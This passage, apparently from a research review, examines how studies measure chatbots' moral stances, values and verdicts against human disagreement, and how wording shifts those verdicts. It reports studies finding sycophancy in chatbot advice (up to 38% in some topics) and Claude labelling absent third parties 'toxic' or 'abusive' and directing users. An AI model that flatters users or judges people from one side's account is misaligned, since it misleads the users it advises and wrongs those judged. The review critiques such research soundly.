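The chatbots were BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo, which were leading or recent systems in 2021. The replies in the paper's examples are mostly a sentence or two long. A current chatbot might write five paragraphs that sympathise with the user, present the other person's side and end with advice, and each part could follow different moral rules.

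The annotators were also a narrow group. Only 25% leaned conservative, and they wrote 22% of the annotations. The corpus is good evidence that people can put a reply's moral stance into words when it has one, but a broader group might have noticed other rules in the same replies, such as rules about obedience or purity.

### Values in real conversations

Researchers need ordinary conversations to estimate how often chatbots express values. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025. They defined a value broadly, as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. The extraction had three main steps:

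1. One Claude model rated how much subjective judgement each conversation required. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) that leaned subjective, such as whether to change careers.
2. Another Claude model listed the values in the chatbot's messages, each in one to four words. Its instructions covered values that a reply only implies, for instance by the way it frames a choice or redirects a request.
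3. The researchers grouped the resulting 3,307 values into a hierarchy with the help of language models.

If a user complains that their job doesn't match their role, a chatbot might suggest reshaping the role or using the mismatch to learn new skills. Huang and colleagues would identify the value in the first reply as personal agency and in the second as professional growth, even if the chatbot doesn't mention any values.

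Claude found at least one value in 98.6% of the subjective conversations, but a value is not necessarily a moral stance. The most common values were helpfulness (23.4%), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), and practical and epistemic values (those concerned with knowledge and reasoning) made up over half of all mentions. In one example from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, a chatbot shortens the titles of plastic food decorations for a shop. Claude listed helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, but found no values when the researchers asked only for those the chatbot had explicitly stated.

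In a small human check, six reviewers examined 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and the extracted values matched their judgement in 98.8% of cases, or 79 of 80. The reviewers were asked to think of the values they would have named and check that Claude's list covered them well. This is a looser test than matching two separately written lists, because a reviewer may accept "respect for religion" on Claude's list without having thought of it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the reviewers agreed with one another, and that Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness in its own replies.

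The reviewers also had trouble telling the chatbot's values from those in text it had written on request. A prayer written for a user expresses religious devotion, but the chatbot hasn't endorsed it. The same problem affects *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026), which used an automatic detector to score 15,881 WildChat conversations for moral foundations. ChatGPT's messages scored higher than users' messages on all five foundations, by 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores stayed roughly level through a conversation and were lower for newer GPT models.

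Mitiaeva and Xiao suggest that language models position themselves as moral authorities. The scores don't establish this, because someone who asks for a patriotic speech will get a reply that expresses loyalty, whatever stance the chatbot would take if asked directly. People may also have used the newer models for different tasks, which could explain some of the decline.

Anthropic's later study, *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), makes it easier to compare models. Claude read 309,815 subjective conversations in 20 languages and marked each of 339 values as present or absent. The researchers then looked for values that tended to occur together, controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values, and found four main contrasts, including warmth against rigour and deference against caution. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 towards warmth. Claude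 was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian.

The differences between models were small compared with those between conversations. No model's average was more than about a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall mean, and the four contrasts together accounted for only 15% of the variation in values. The contrasts also describe a reply's manner more than its moral view. The woman could get the same advice, to apologise, from a warm model and a rigorous one.

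*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In some conversations, Claude acted as a moral arbiter. It called people outside the conversation "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive", and told users what to do about the relationship without asking what they valued. These replies take an obvious moral stance, based on one person's account.

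Even the most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Most of Claude's judgements of third parties wouldn't be severe enough to count, so this rate doesn't measure how often Claude makes them. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate risk of distortion, so their approval is weak evidence that a stance was sound.

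The second study, Anthropic's analysis of personal guidance, measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. According to a passage quoted on Willison's blog (2026), a classifier found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier looked at whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. A low rate suggests that Claude was willing to disagree, but doesn't show which moral views it defended.

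Outsiders can't easily check such figures, because the conversations are private and Claude does the labelling. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let outside groups, including the AI evaluation organisation METR, write fixed questions for Claude to answer about a sample of conversations. The groups can decide what to measure, but they still depend on Claude's reading of the replies.

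### Are neutrality and refusal stances?

A reply can be neutral about one question while taking a side on another. In a second WildChat conversation that Huang and colleagues reprint, a user asks a chatbot to prove that foreign-exchange trading is forbidden in Islam. The chatbot says that taking a position on a religious matter would be inappropriate for it, summarises the arguments on both sides and recommends consulting a qualified scholar. When the user insists, it declines again. Claude listed the chatbot's values as epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise.

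The chatbot's reply takes a stance on who should answer the question, though not on whether the trading is forbidden. It expresses a view about the chatbot's own conduct and assumes that scholars are the right people to ask. A believer who thinks that everyone should interpret the texts for themselves could reasonably object to that assumption.

A balanced reply can also imply a view on the question. If someone asks whether they may hit a partner who lied to them, a reply that lists points for and against treats hitting as a serious option. The chatbot's balanced reply to the trading question is different, because it accurately reported a disagreement among Islamic scholars.

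Whether a refusal is a stance depends on the reason for it. A chatbot takes a clear moral stance when it won't help someone spy on a neighbour and explains that the neighbour has a right to privacy, but it takes none when it can't open an attachment. Huang and colleagues blurred this difference by telling Claude to classify any refusal as "strong resistance", the same category as replies that actively promote opposing values. Claude didn't follow this instruction consistently. It classified the trading conversation as "neutral acknowledgment", although the chatbot had declined the user's request.

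Reviewers agreed with Claude's choice among these response types 90% of the time, the lowest rate for any feature they checked. The 3.0% of subjective conversations that Claude classified as strong resistance is therefore only a rough estimate of how often it opposed a user on moral grounds.

Treating every silence as a stance goes too far. If any reply counts as taking a side, the claim that chatbots take moral stances can't be wrong, and we can learn nothing from it about a particular chatbot. A stricter approach would count an implied stance only if several annotators, working separately, wrote compatible rules of thumb for the reply, and if another plausible reply to the same question would have broken those rules. The Moral Integrity Corpus's "neither" option helps by letting an annotator record that a reply takes no side on a rule.

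Presenting the same conflict from the other side in a second conversation can also show whether a chatbot sides with whoever is asking. ELEPHANT's moral test does this, as did Klem and Peters' experiment. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, couldn't use this test because it didn't include the other partner's version. It instead recorded whether the chatbot challenged the user, which is weaker evidence of a sound stance because a chatbot can also challenge a user who was in the right.

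## Comparing a model's verdicts with the spread of human verdicts

If 60% of people say a woman wronged her friend by lying about a birthday dinner, a model that reproduces this split blames her in about 60% of its answers. On a benchmark of majority labels, this model scores worse than one that blames her every time. To find out whether a model represents disagreement, researchers have to ask it the same question many times and compare how often it gives each verdict with how often people do.

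### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares models' verdicts with the spread of human verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas, using 51,776 human judgements. The dilemmas come from r/AmITheAsshole, the forum that also supplied Scruples, and date from July to December 2024. The researchers kept only the two most common verdicts, treating "at fault" as "unacceptable" and "not at fault" as "acceptable".

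To make it harder for models to recall a post and its votes, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma without the forum's typical phrasing. They asked it three times whether the retelling resembled a post from the forum, and kept the 7.2% of dilemmas that it never flagged. This removes retellings that read like forum posts, but a model could still recall the events.

The retelling also reduced the models' bias towards the narrator. With the original posts, models came much closer to the forum's votes when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator than when over 90% blamed the narrator. After the retelling, they matched the votes about equally well in both cases. That makes the test fairer, but people who ask a chatbot for advice usually tell the story from their own side, so the results from the retold posts may understate how often a chatbot wrongly sides with its user.

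Some retellings leave it unclear whose behaviour the model should judge. In one, a supervisor disciplines her younger sister, a new cashier, over a rule about receipts. The prompt uses the phrase "the main actor", which could mean either sister, whereas the forum's users knew who had posted. A model may therefore disagree with the forum only because it judged a different person.

Each model judged each dilemma as many times as there were human judgements. The measure for dilemma *i* is

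Δ*ᵢ* = |*hᵢ* − *mᵢ*|,

where *hᵢ* is the share of people who answered "acceptable" and *mᵢ* is the share of the model's answers that did. If 60% of people and 90% of the model's answers say "acceptable", the gap is 0.30.

### How large the gaps are

In the main comparison, the best single models had an average gap of about 0.25, although the full results put OpenAI's o1 slightly lower, at 0.23. A panel that picked a model at random for each answer had a gap of 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a particular age and gender didn't help, with a gap of 0.29. The models matched people closely when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but when commenters were split almost evenly, the gap was about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models.

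These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how simple predictors would score. One predictor always gives the majority verdict, and another always divides its answers evenly. A third, the perfect simulator, draws its answers from the true label distribution. Even the perfect simulator would have a gap above zero, because both its answers and the human votes are limited samples.

The dataset has an average of 32 judgements per dilemma. If 32 human judgements and 32 model answers come from the same distribution, in which a share *p* says "acceptable", the difference between the two samples' shares has a standard deviation of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/32). For an even split this is 0.125. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the two shares would differ by about 0.10 on average.

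| Share of people who agree | Always gives the majority verdict | Always splits evenly | Perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The rows use the midpoints of the dataset's five consensus levels, which contain almost equal numbers of dilemmas. An average gap of 0.25 could therefore come from a model that always gives the majority verdict or from one that always splits its answers evenly. The models behave more like the first, since the results by consensus level show small gaps when people agree and large gaps when they don't.

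Russo and colleagues conclude that alignment deteriorates as human disagreement increases. This is true of their measure, but it doesn't show that models understand contested dilemmas less well, because a model that always identified the popular verdict would show an even steeper decline. The results do show that the models' answers vary too little. The gaps of 0.30 to 0.34 are at least three times what a perfect simulator would get, so sampling noise can't explain them.

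A model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, also affects the gap. At a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, the single models' gaps ranged from 0.29 to 0.41. A model that never varies its answer can't get its gap below 0.25 on these dilemmas, however well it predicts people's opinions.

Mixing models adds little variety if they mostly lean the same way, which may be why the panel's advantage was small. The 11 older models in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* also agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11 to 0.16.

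It is unclear whether the models tested on the Moral Dilemma Dataset were too lenient, because two versions of the paper give conflicting figures for the human votes. The earlier version, by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), reports that the models usually settled on "acceptable" in contested cases. It gives the human votes as 63% "not at fault" and 27% "at fault", but the 2026 version reverses these figures. The 2025 figures are more plausible, because most voters in Scruples also blamed the other party.

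Some researchers measure sampling noise directly. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) splits human respondents into random halves and measures how much the halves differ. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares a Qwen model's responses about affordable housing with people's. The average distance was 0.561 between Qwen and people, but only 0.098 between two matched human samples, so little of Qwen's error was sampling noise.

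### The values in the rationales

Each judgement in the Moral Dilemma Dataset came with a written rationale. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values mentioned in these rationales, then grouped 3,783 expressions into 60 values, such as privacy, loyalty and tradition. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine values appeared in both top tens. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

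Part of this difference probably comes from comparing a few models with a crowd. The human rationales came from thousands of commenters, each with their own vocabulary and concerns. One person justifying a verdict 32 times might also keep returning to the same few values. The comparison is still fair for someone who wants to replace a crowd with a model, but it doesn't show that a model considers fewer values than an individual does.

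The paper's list of neglected values is harder to interpret. Inclusivity has the largest shortfall, with people mentioning it 41% more often than models. This figure can't compare shares of all mentions, because the 50 values outside the models' top ten made up 18.4% of the models' mentions but at least 64.8% of people's, so they were on average about 3.5 times as common among people. The 41% may compare raw counts, which also depend on how many values each side mentioned in total.

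A rationale can mention a value that had no influence on the verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* reports that models can choose the same label as most people but give different reasons.

### Steering a model with value profiles

Russo and colleagues tried to reduce both gaps with a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in the human rationales.
2. Estimate a separate distribution of values for each topic. A parameter, *α*, controls how closely it follows the overall distribution.
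3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles from its topic's distribution as there were human judgements. A profile might give weights to three values.
4. Show the model one profile at a time and tell it to judge the dilemma entirely by those values.

In one dilemma, someone with two children could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but doesn't want to. A profile dominated by family might lead the model to call refusing unacceptable, while one dominated by child welfare might lead it to say the opposite. The profiles don't show how people voted on the dilemma.

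With this method, the average gap reportedly fell from 22 percentage points for the panel to 8, and from 31 to 5 for the dilemmas closest to an even split. The models' ten most common values also fell from 81.6% to 51.3% of mentions. This drop is less impressive because the prompt specifies which values to use.

The reported gaps are surprisingly small given the sampling noise. A perfect simulator would have an overall gap of about 8 points, the same as the model's, and a gap of about 10 points on contested dilemmas, where the model's is only 5. Even if the model's probability of answering "acceptable" equalled the recorded human share in every contested dilemma, the share of "acceptable" among its 32 answers to each would differ from the human share by about 7 points on average.

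More votes on the contested dilemmas could reduce the noise, but two samples would each need about 127 judgements to differ by only 5 points on average. Russo and colleagues report an average of 42 replies per post, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so the contested dilemmas can't typically have had that many judgements. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because the result is an average over 324 dilemmas.

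One possible explanation is that the researchers averaged the model's shares over several runs before comparing them with the votes, which would remove most of the model's own noise. They used ten random seeds when they tested different values of *α*. But a coin toss averaged the same way would also have a gap of only 5 or 6 points, because the recorded share of "acceptable" votes in this group is between 40% and 60% by definition. The 5-point gap is therefore very weak evidence that steering reproduces the reasons people disagree.

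The overall improvement is better evidence, because a coin toss would do badly on dilemmas where people agree. Profiles based on moral foundations theory didn't improve on the panel, so varying the prompt isn't enough by itself.

The most trustworthy figure comes from 300 dilemmas that the researchers hadn't used to build their list of values, where the gap fell from 24 points to 11. On the main dataset, they report results for the best of five settings of *α*, and the other four gave gaps of 11.6 to 18.2 points. Choosing *α* on the same dilemmas used for the final score tends to make a method look better than it is.

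A test with more votes per dilemma could measure small gaps properly. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas from the same forum, or about 406 per dilemma. With as many model answers per dilemma, a perfect simulator would show an average gap of only about 3 percentage points by chance on an evenly split dilemma.

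### Newer models and other kinds of question

The models Russo and colleagues tested are now old. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas designed to be ambiguous. In each, a person can break a moral rule, for instance by killing a gang leader to save hostages. Newer models from most developers were more likely to follow the rule consistently, whereas earlier research had found models close to evenly divided. If people still disagree about these dilemmas, newer models may represent that disagreement worse.

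Sauter and Schirmer's comparison with people is too small to settle this. They surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios and classed each result as mostly for breaking the rule, mostly against, or divided. The best model from each developer matched the human class in 35% to 65% of scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. With only 20 scenarios, each figure has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

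The gap between models and people doesn't always grow as people disagree more. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares models' relationship advice with top comments on Reddit. The gap was 0.17 for posts where at least 50% of commenters favoured leaving the relationship, and 0.34 where at least 80% did. A model that is reluctant to tell anyone to leave will differ most from people when nearly everyone says to leave. The study selected posts only for agreement on leaving, so it doesn't show what happens when nearly everyone says to stay.

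Offering only two verdicts can also exaggerate disagreement. People who are evenly split on whether someone may refuse to pay for a brother's degree might mostly agree that a small loan would be fine. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) adds a compromise and a reframed option to two original choices. When people chose one of the added options, GPT-5 also did so in 79.5% of cases for one type of dilemma and 66.0% for the other. It matched their exact choice from the four options much less often (38.2% and 33.9% across all cases).

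### Whose disagreement?

The forum's users chose whether to join, which posts to read, and whether to comment. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that this favours people who are comfortable discussing personal matters online, and that the dataset probably reflects Anglo-American norms.

Forum users may also influence one another's votes through their comments. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, 2,159 people each judged two dilemmas, then judged them again after some participants had seen how the forum voted. Seeing the split tripled the share of judgements that changed or became less confident, from 5.3% to 15.9%. The share was 27.3% among people who learned they were in the minority.

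A model can also match the whole population while being wrong about the groups within it. In an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that reverses the groups gets the overall 50–50 split right but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Real models fit some groups better than others. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, nine of the 11 models matched people aged 18 to 29 better than any other age group, although the task was to estimate other people's opinions.

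### Comparisons across countries

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the strength of the preference for saving more lives in four countries: 0.68 in the United States, 0.53 in Mexico, 0.21 in China and 0.00 in Japan. The scale runs from the weakest preference among 117 countries to the strongest, so a score of 0.00 doesn't mean that people in Japan are indifferent. A model that showed the same preference everywhere would misrepresent some of these countries.

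*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, discusses repeats of this experiment with language models. It reports that larger models agree closely with overall human preferences but apply them almost without exception, while people's choices are more mixed. Russo and colleagues found a similar pattern for everyday dilemmas.

Translating a dilemma is not enough to test whether a model represents another culture. In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) gave five models 847 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. The models were more lenient than the forum's users, and their verdicts changed when the researchers translated the posts. A changed verdict could mean that the model had adapted to the norms of people who speak the new language, or that it was unreliable. Researchers can't tell which from the forum's votes, because the votes come from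 an English-speaking community.

The UniMoral dataset, introduced in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), is better suited to this question because it has annotators for each of its languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish). But speakers of one language can come from different cultures. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm and still overlook substantial disagreement there.

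### Should an adviser mirror the split?

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways a model could handle disagreement. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people do. A steerable model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies. An Overton model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, and can do so in a single reply.

The distributional approach makes sense for predicting how many people in a survey hold each view, but it is a poor way to advise someone. If people split 60–40 on the birthday lie, a chatbot that mirrored them would tell six in ten users in the woman's position that they had wronged their friend, and the rest that they hadn't. Each user would see one verdict, chosen more or less at random, and would learn nothing about the disagreement.

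There is still a good reason not to give everyone the majority verdict, because a chatbot with millions of users could turn a view held by 60% of people into nearly all the advice its users receive. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that training models to converge on one answer risks favouring some perspectives and excluding others. A reply that sets out the main views avoids this without picking a verdict at random.

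Russo and colleagues tested a version of their method that combines several value profiles into one reply. A hundred people each compared these combined replies with ordinary ones for five dilemmas. They rated the combined replies as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale), but not as significantly more useful. They preferred the combined reply in 51.6% of comparisons (258 of 500). Russo and colleagues report this preference as statistically significant (*p* = 0.032), but 500 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven almost half the time.

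Listing views can also become a way to avoid helping. A user who asks whether to report a colleague's fraud needs more than a summary of what different people think. A chatbot can state which answer seems better supported, explain why others disagree, and list the facts that would change its answer. It also shouldn't leave out the disagreement when the user asks it to. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), which argues that models must make disagreement visible, includes a test prompt in which someone whose partner forgot their anniversary insists on being told to leave the partner.

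Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that reporting disagreement can itself influence people's judgements. After seeing only percentages, without any new arguments, some people changed their minds or lost confidence, while others became more confident. The researchers stress that neither popularity nor certainty shows which side is right. A chatbot that reports a split should therefore say whose opinions it describes and give the reasons on each side, so that users don't have to rely on the size of the majority.

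## Testing whether a model's verdict survives rewording

Suppose a chatbot is asked whether a woman wronged her friend by lying, and it picks "(A) she wronged her friend" over "(B) she did not". A researcher swaps the two answers and the chatbot picks A again, which now clears her. These replies suggest that the chatbot tends to pick A, so they aren't evidence of how it judges the lie. A verdict is evidence of a moral view only to the extent that it depends on the morally relevant facts rather than on letters, order or punctuation. Giving the same verdict after such changes is only a minimum requirement, since a model can be wrong every time.

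### How MoralChoice separates uncertainty from inconsistency

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, built MoralChoice, a survey of moral scenarios for language models. Each scenario has a short description and two possible actions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the question in six forms. There are three templates (answer A or B, repeat the chosen action, or say yes or no to preferring one action over the other), each with the actions in both orders.
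2. Ask each form 5 or 10 times at a temperature of 1, starting afresh each time.
3. Use fixed rules to match each reply to an action, so that "A" and a repetition of the action's text count as the same choice.
4. For each form, calculate the share of valid replies that favour each action, then average over the six forms.

The share in one form estimates the model's action likelihood, and the average estimates its marginal action likelihood. Scherrer and colleagues measure uncertainty with entropy. If the model chooses one of two actions with probability *p*, the entropy is

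*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it splits evenly. Two measures then describe how the model behaves within a form and between forms:

- QF-E, the average question-form-specific action entropy, is the mean of the six forms' entropies. It measures uncertainty within a form.
- QF-C, or question-form consistency, is 1 minus the average divergence between each form's action likelihoods and the overall average. It equals 1 if every form produces the same probabilities.

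When all question forms have equal weight, the entropy of the marginal action likelihood equals QF-E + (1 − QF-C). Total uncertainty is therefore the sum of uncertainty within forms (QF-E) and inconsistency between them (1 − QF-C).

Suppose the woman who skipped the birthday dinner can tell her friend the truth or say she was ill. Three hypothetical models each choose the truth 60% of the time overall, and only the order of the options affects their answers.

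| Model | Chooses truth when listed first | Chooses truth when listed second | Total entropy | Within forms (QF-E) | Between forms (1 − QF-C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.000 |
| Mixed | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.971 | 0.675 | 0.296 |
| Driven by order | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.971 | 0.361 | 0.610 |

These models differ in the two parts but not in the total. Scherrer and colleagues class a model as uncertain if its QF-E is above 0.7 and as inconsistent if its QF-C is below 0.6. The consistency threshold is lenient, because a model that behaved like the mixed one throughout the survey would count as both certain and consistent even though its usual answer reverses when the options swap places.

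A model that answered by coin toss would still show an inconsistency of about 0.06, because each form gets only 10 replies. If a model gave no valid reply to a form, the researchers set its action likelihood to 0.5, so a refusal looks like indecision.

### What the survey found in 2023

Scherrer and colleagues gave the survey to 28 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4, so the results are dated. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most annotators had agreed that one action was clearly preferable. Most models strongly favoured that action. But at least seven models strongly favoured cheating at cards by dealing from the bottom of the deck.

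Six of the smallest models were much less certain than the others, for two different reasons. Three from OpenAI were fairly certain within each form of a question but changed their answers with the order and template. The other three, from Google and BigScience, were uncertain however the researchers asked. Retraining a model to follow instructions might reduce the OpenAI models' inconsistency, but it wouldn't necessarily give the Google and BigScience models a clearer preference.

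Most models were uncertain in the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, where both actions were designed to be objectionable. But seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, clearly favoured one action, with an average entropy equivalent to a split of about 80–20. The preferences of GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 were also similar, with correlations of at least 0.75. All four, for example, strongly preferred refusing to help a terminally ill mother end her life. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement. A firm answer to a hard question isn't necessarily a fault, but agreement between similarly trained models is weak evidence that the answer is right.

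### Labels, order and punctuation

A model's preference for an option label can look like a moral principle. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined a study that had given language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the original study's scenarios that pitted more lives against fewer, "Case 1" spared the larger group 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to favour saving more lives, and a similar imbalance would make it appear to prefer pets to people. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama-2-7B's apparent preferences reversed.

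They then balanced the options and tested four open models on 16 versions of the prompt. The versions changed the labels, the order, or the marks between sections, or turned the final instruction into a question. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the four, changed about 20% of its answers when only the labels changed. It gave the same answer in all 16 versions for just 12.6% of dilemmas. Some of these changes in its answers are probably random, because the temperature was 0.6 and the researchers compared every version with a single set of original answers.

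The same model did much better when one option killed people and the other killed nobody. On average, it chose the option that killed nobody 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters, and it answered correctly in all 16 versions for 64.5% of scenarios. So it could follow the task, and wording affected its answers most when the moral choice was hard.

A study of whether rewording changes a model's verdict also needs to measure how often the verdict changes when the input stays the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this with four models and 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Their surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Their point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary. For some stories,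 they changed only the instructions.

| Verdicts that changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical runs not unanimous | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Point-of-view edits | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |

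Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. Their comparison understates the effect because it measures inconsistency by how often three runs on the original text disagree, but measures the effect of an edit by how often one new answer differs from the most common of those three. Three runs have more chances to disagree. If a model wavers between two verdicts, a single rerun of the original would differ from the most common answer only one third to two thirds as often as the three runs disagree. For GPT-4.1 that is 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% for surface edits.

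The larger effects may also be overstated. The prompts for the point-of-view edits used different instructions to suit the new format, so the change in narration may not explain all of the change in verdicts. The tests of instructions used 100 stories split equally among four verdicts, whereas over half the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. Those verdicts are the most stable, so the smaller sample makes instructions look more disruptive than they would be across the forum.

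Removing the answer options had the biggest effect. When models received only the story, the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of replies gave no verdict. A high score on a forced-choice benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to the advice the same model gives in ordinary conversation.

### Saying "no" and doing nothing

Few of these studies tested people on the same changes, so most can't show whether people would have done better. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with models in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models, then ran two more studies with 474 and 491 people. 404 Media lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

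Both people and models showed omission bias, a tendency to favour inaction over action, but the models' bias was stronger. Most models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. In an example from 404 Media, someone on an important call learns that a roommate has a serious problem. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both to leaving the call to help and to staying on it instead of helping. The third study found both biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. A comparison of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that training them as chatbots was the likely cause.

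Omission bias, the preference for inaction, could reflect a moral view, though perhaps an exaggerated one, since some moral theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The "no" bias is a different problem because no moral theory supports both answers about the roommate.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined the "no" bias in ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. A yes-or-no answer combines the verdict, the word used to express it and that word's place in the list of options. Huang separated these by asking both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", reversing the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

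Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always saying "no" and 0 means no bias. The word "no" itself accounted for −0.70 of this score, and its position for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear tendency to accept or reject what the question proposed.

GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, appeared almost unbiased on the ordinary yes-or-no test, with a score of only −0.08. But with neutral labels, it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. A pull away from the word "yes" may have cancelled this out in the ordinary test. Reversing the question and the order is therefore not enough to show that a model is free of bias.

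More reasoning reduced some of these biases. Sonnet 4.5's overall bias moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's bias towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22. But GPT-5.4-mini's overall bias rose from 0.01 to 0.19 with some reasoning and was still 0.11 with more. All ten models had at least one measurable bias, although every component was small for Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning.

The biases were largest when a model was close to undecided and nearly vanished when it clearly favoured one action. A benchmark full of easy cases can therefore hide them.

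Huang also found a practical remedy in letting the model state its decision in its own words and having another model classify it. The models chose an action in 97.5% of replies, and classifiers from two developers agreed on 99.3% of them. The verdicts also correlated well with the models' numerical ratings of the same actions (a median of 0.87). Models chose an action far more often than in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's open-ended test, probably because Huang asked for a decision while that test supplied only the story.

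### Irrelevant emotional context

People's moral behaviour may also depend on irrelevant circumstances. Experiments have linked pleasant smells to more helping and lawnmower noise to less, although critics dispute some of this evidence. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested models for a similar effect in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 30 very short stories and 30 pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant, and showed them to models before asking moral questions. An unpleasant story might describe a foul smell.

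The models tested with these stories were Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1. In MoralChoice's low-ambiguity scenarios, where the right answer is meant to be obvious, unpleasant stories lowered Llama's probability of choosing the moral action by an average of 29.7 percentage points. But the drop was at most 9 points when measured against neutral stories, so most of it came from adding any story at all.

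Emotion mattered more when the models judged other people's behaviour. Unpleasant stories raised Gemma's probability of calling an everyday action wrong by 48 points compared with no story, and by 53 points compared with a neutral one. On longer posts from Reddit, verdict probabilities shifted by up to 28 points on average, but in less predictable directions.

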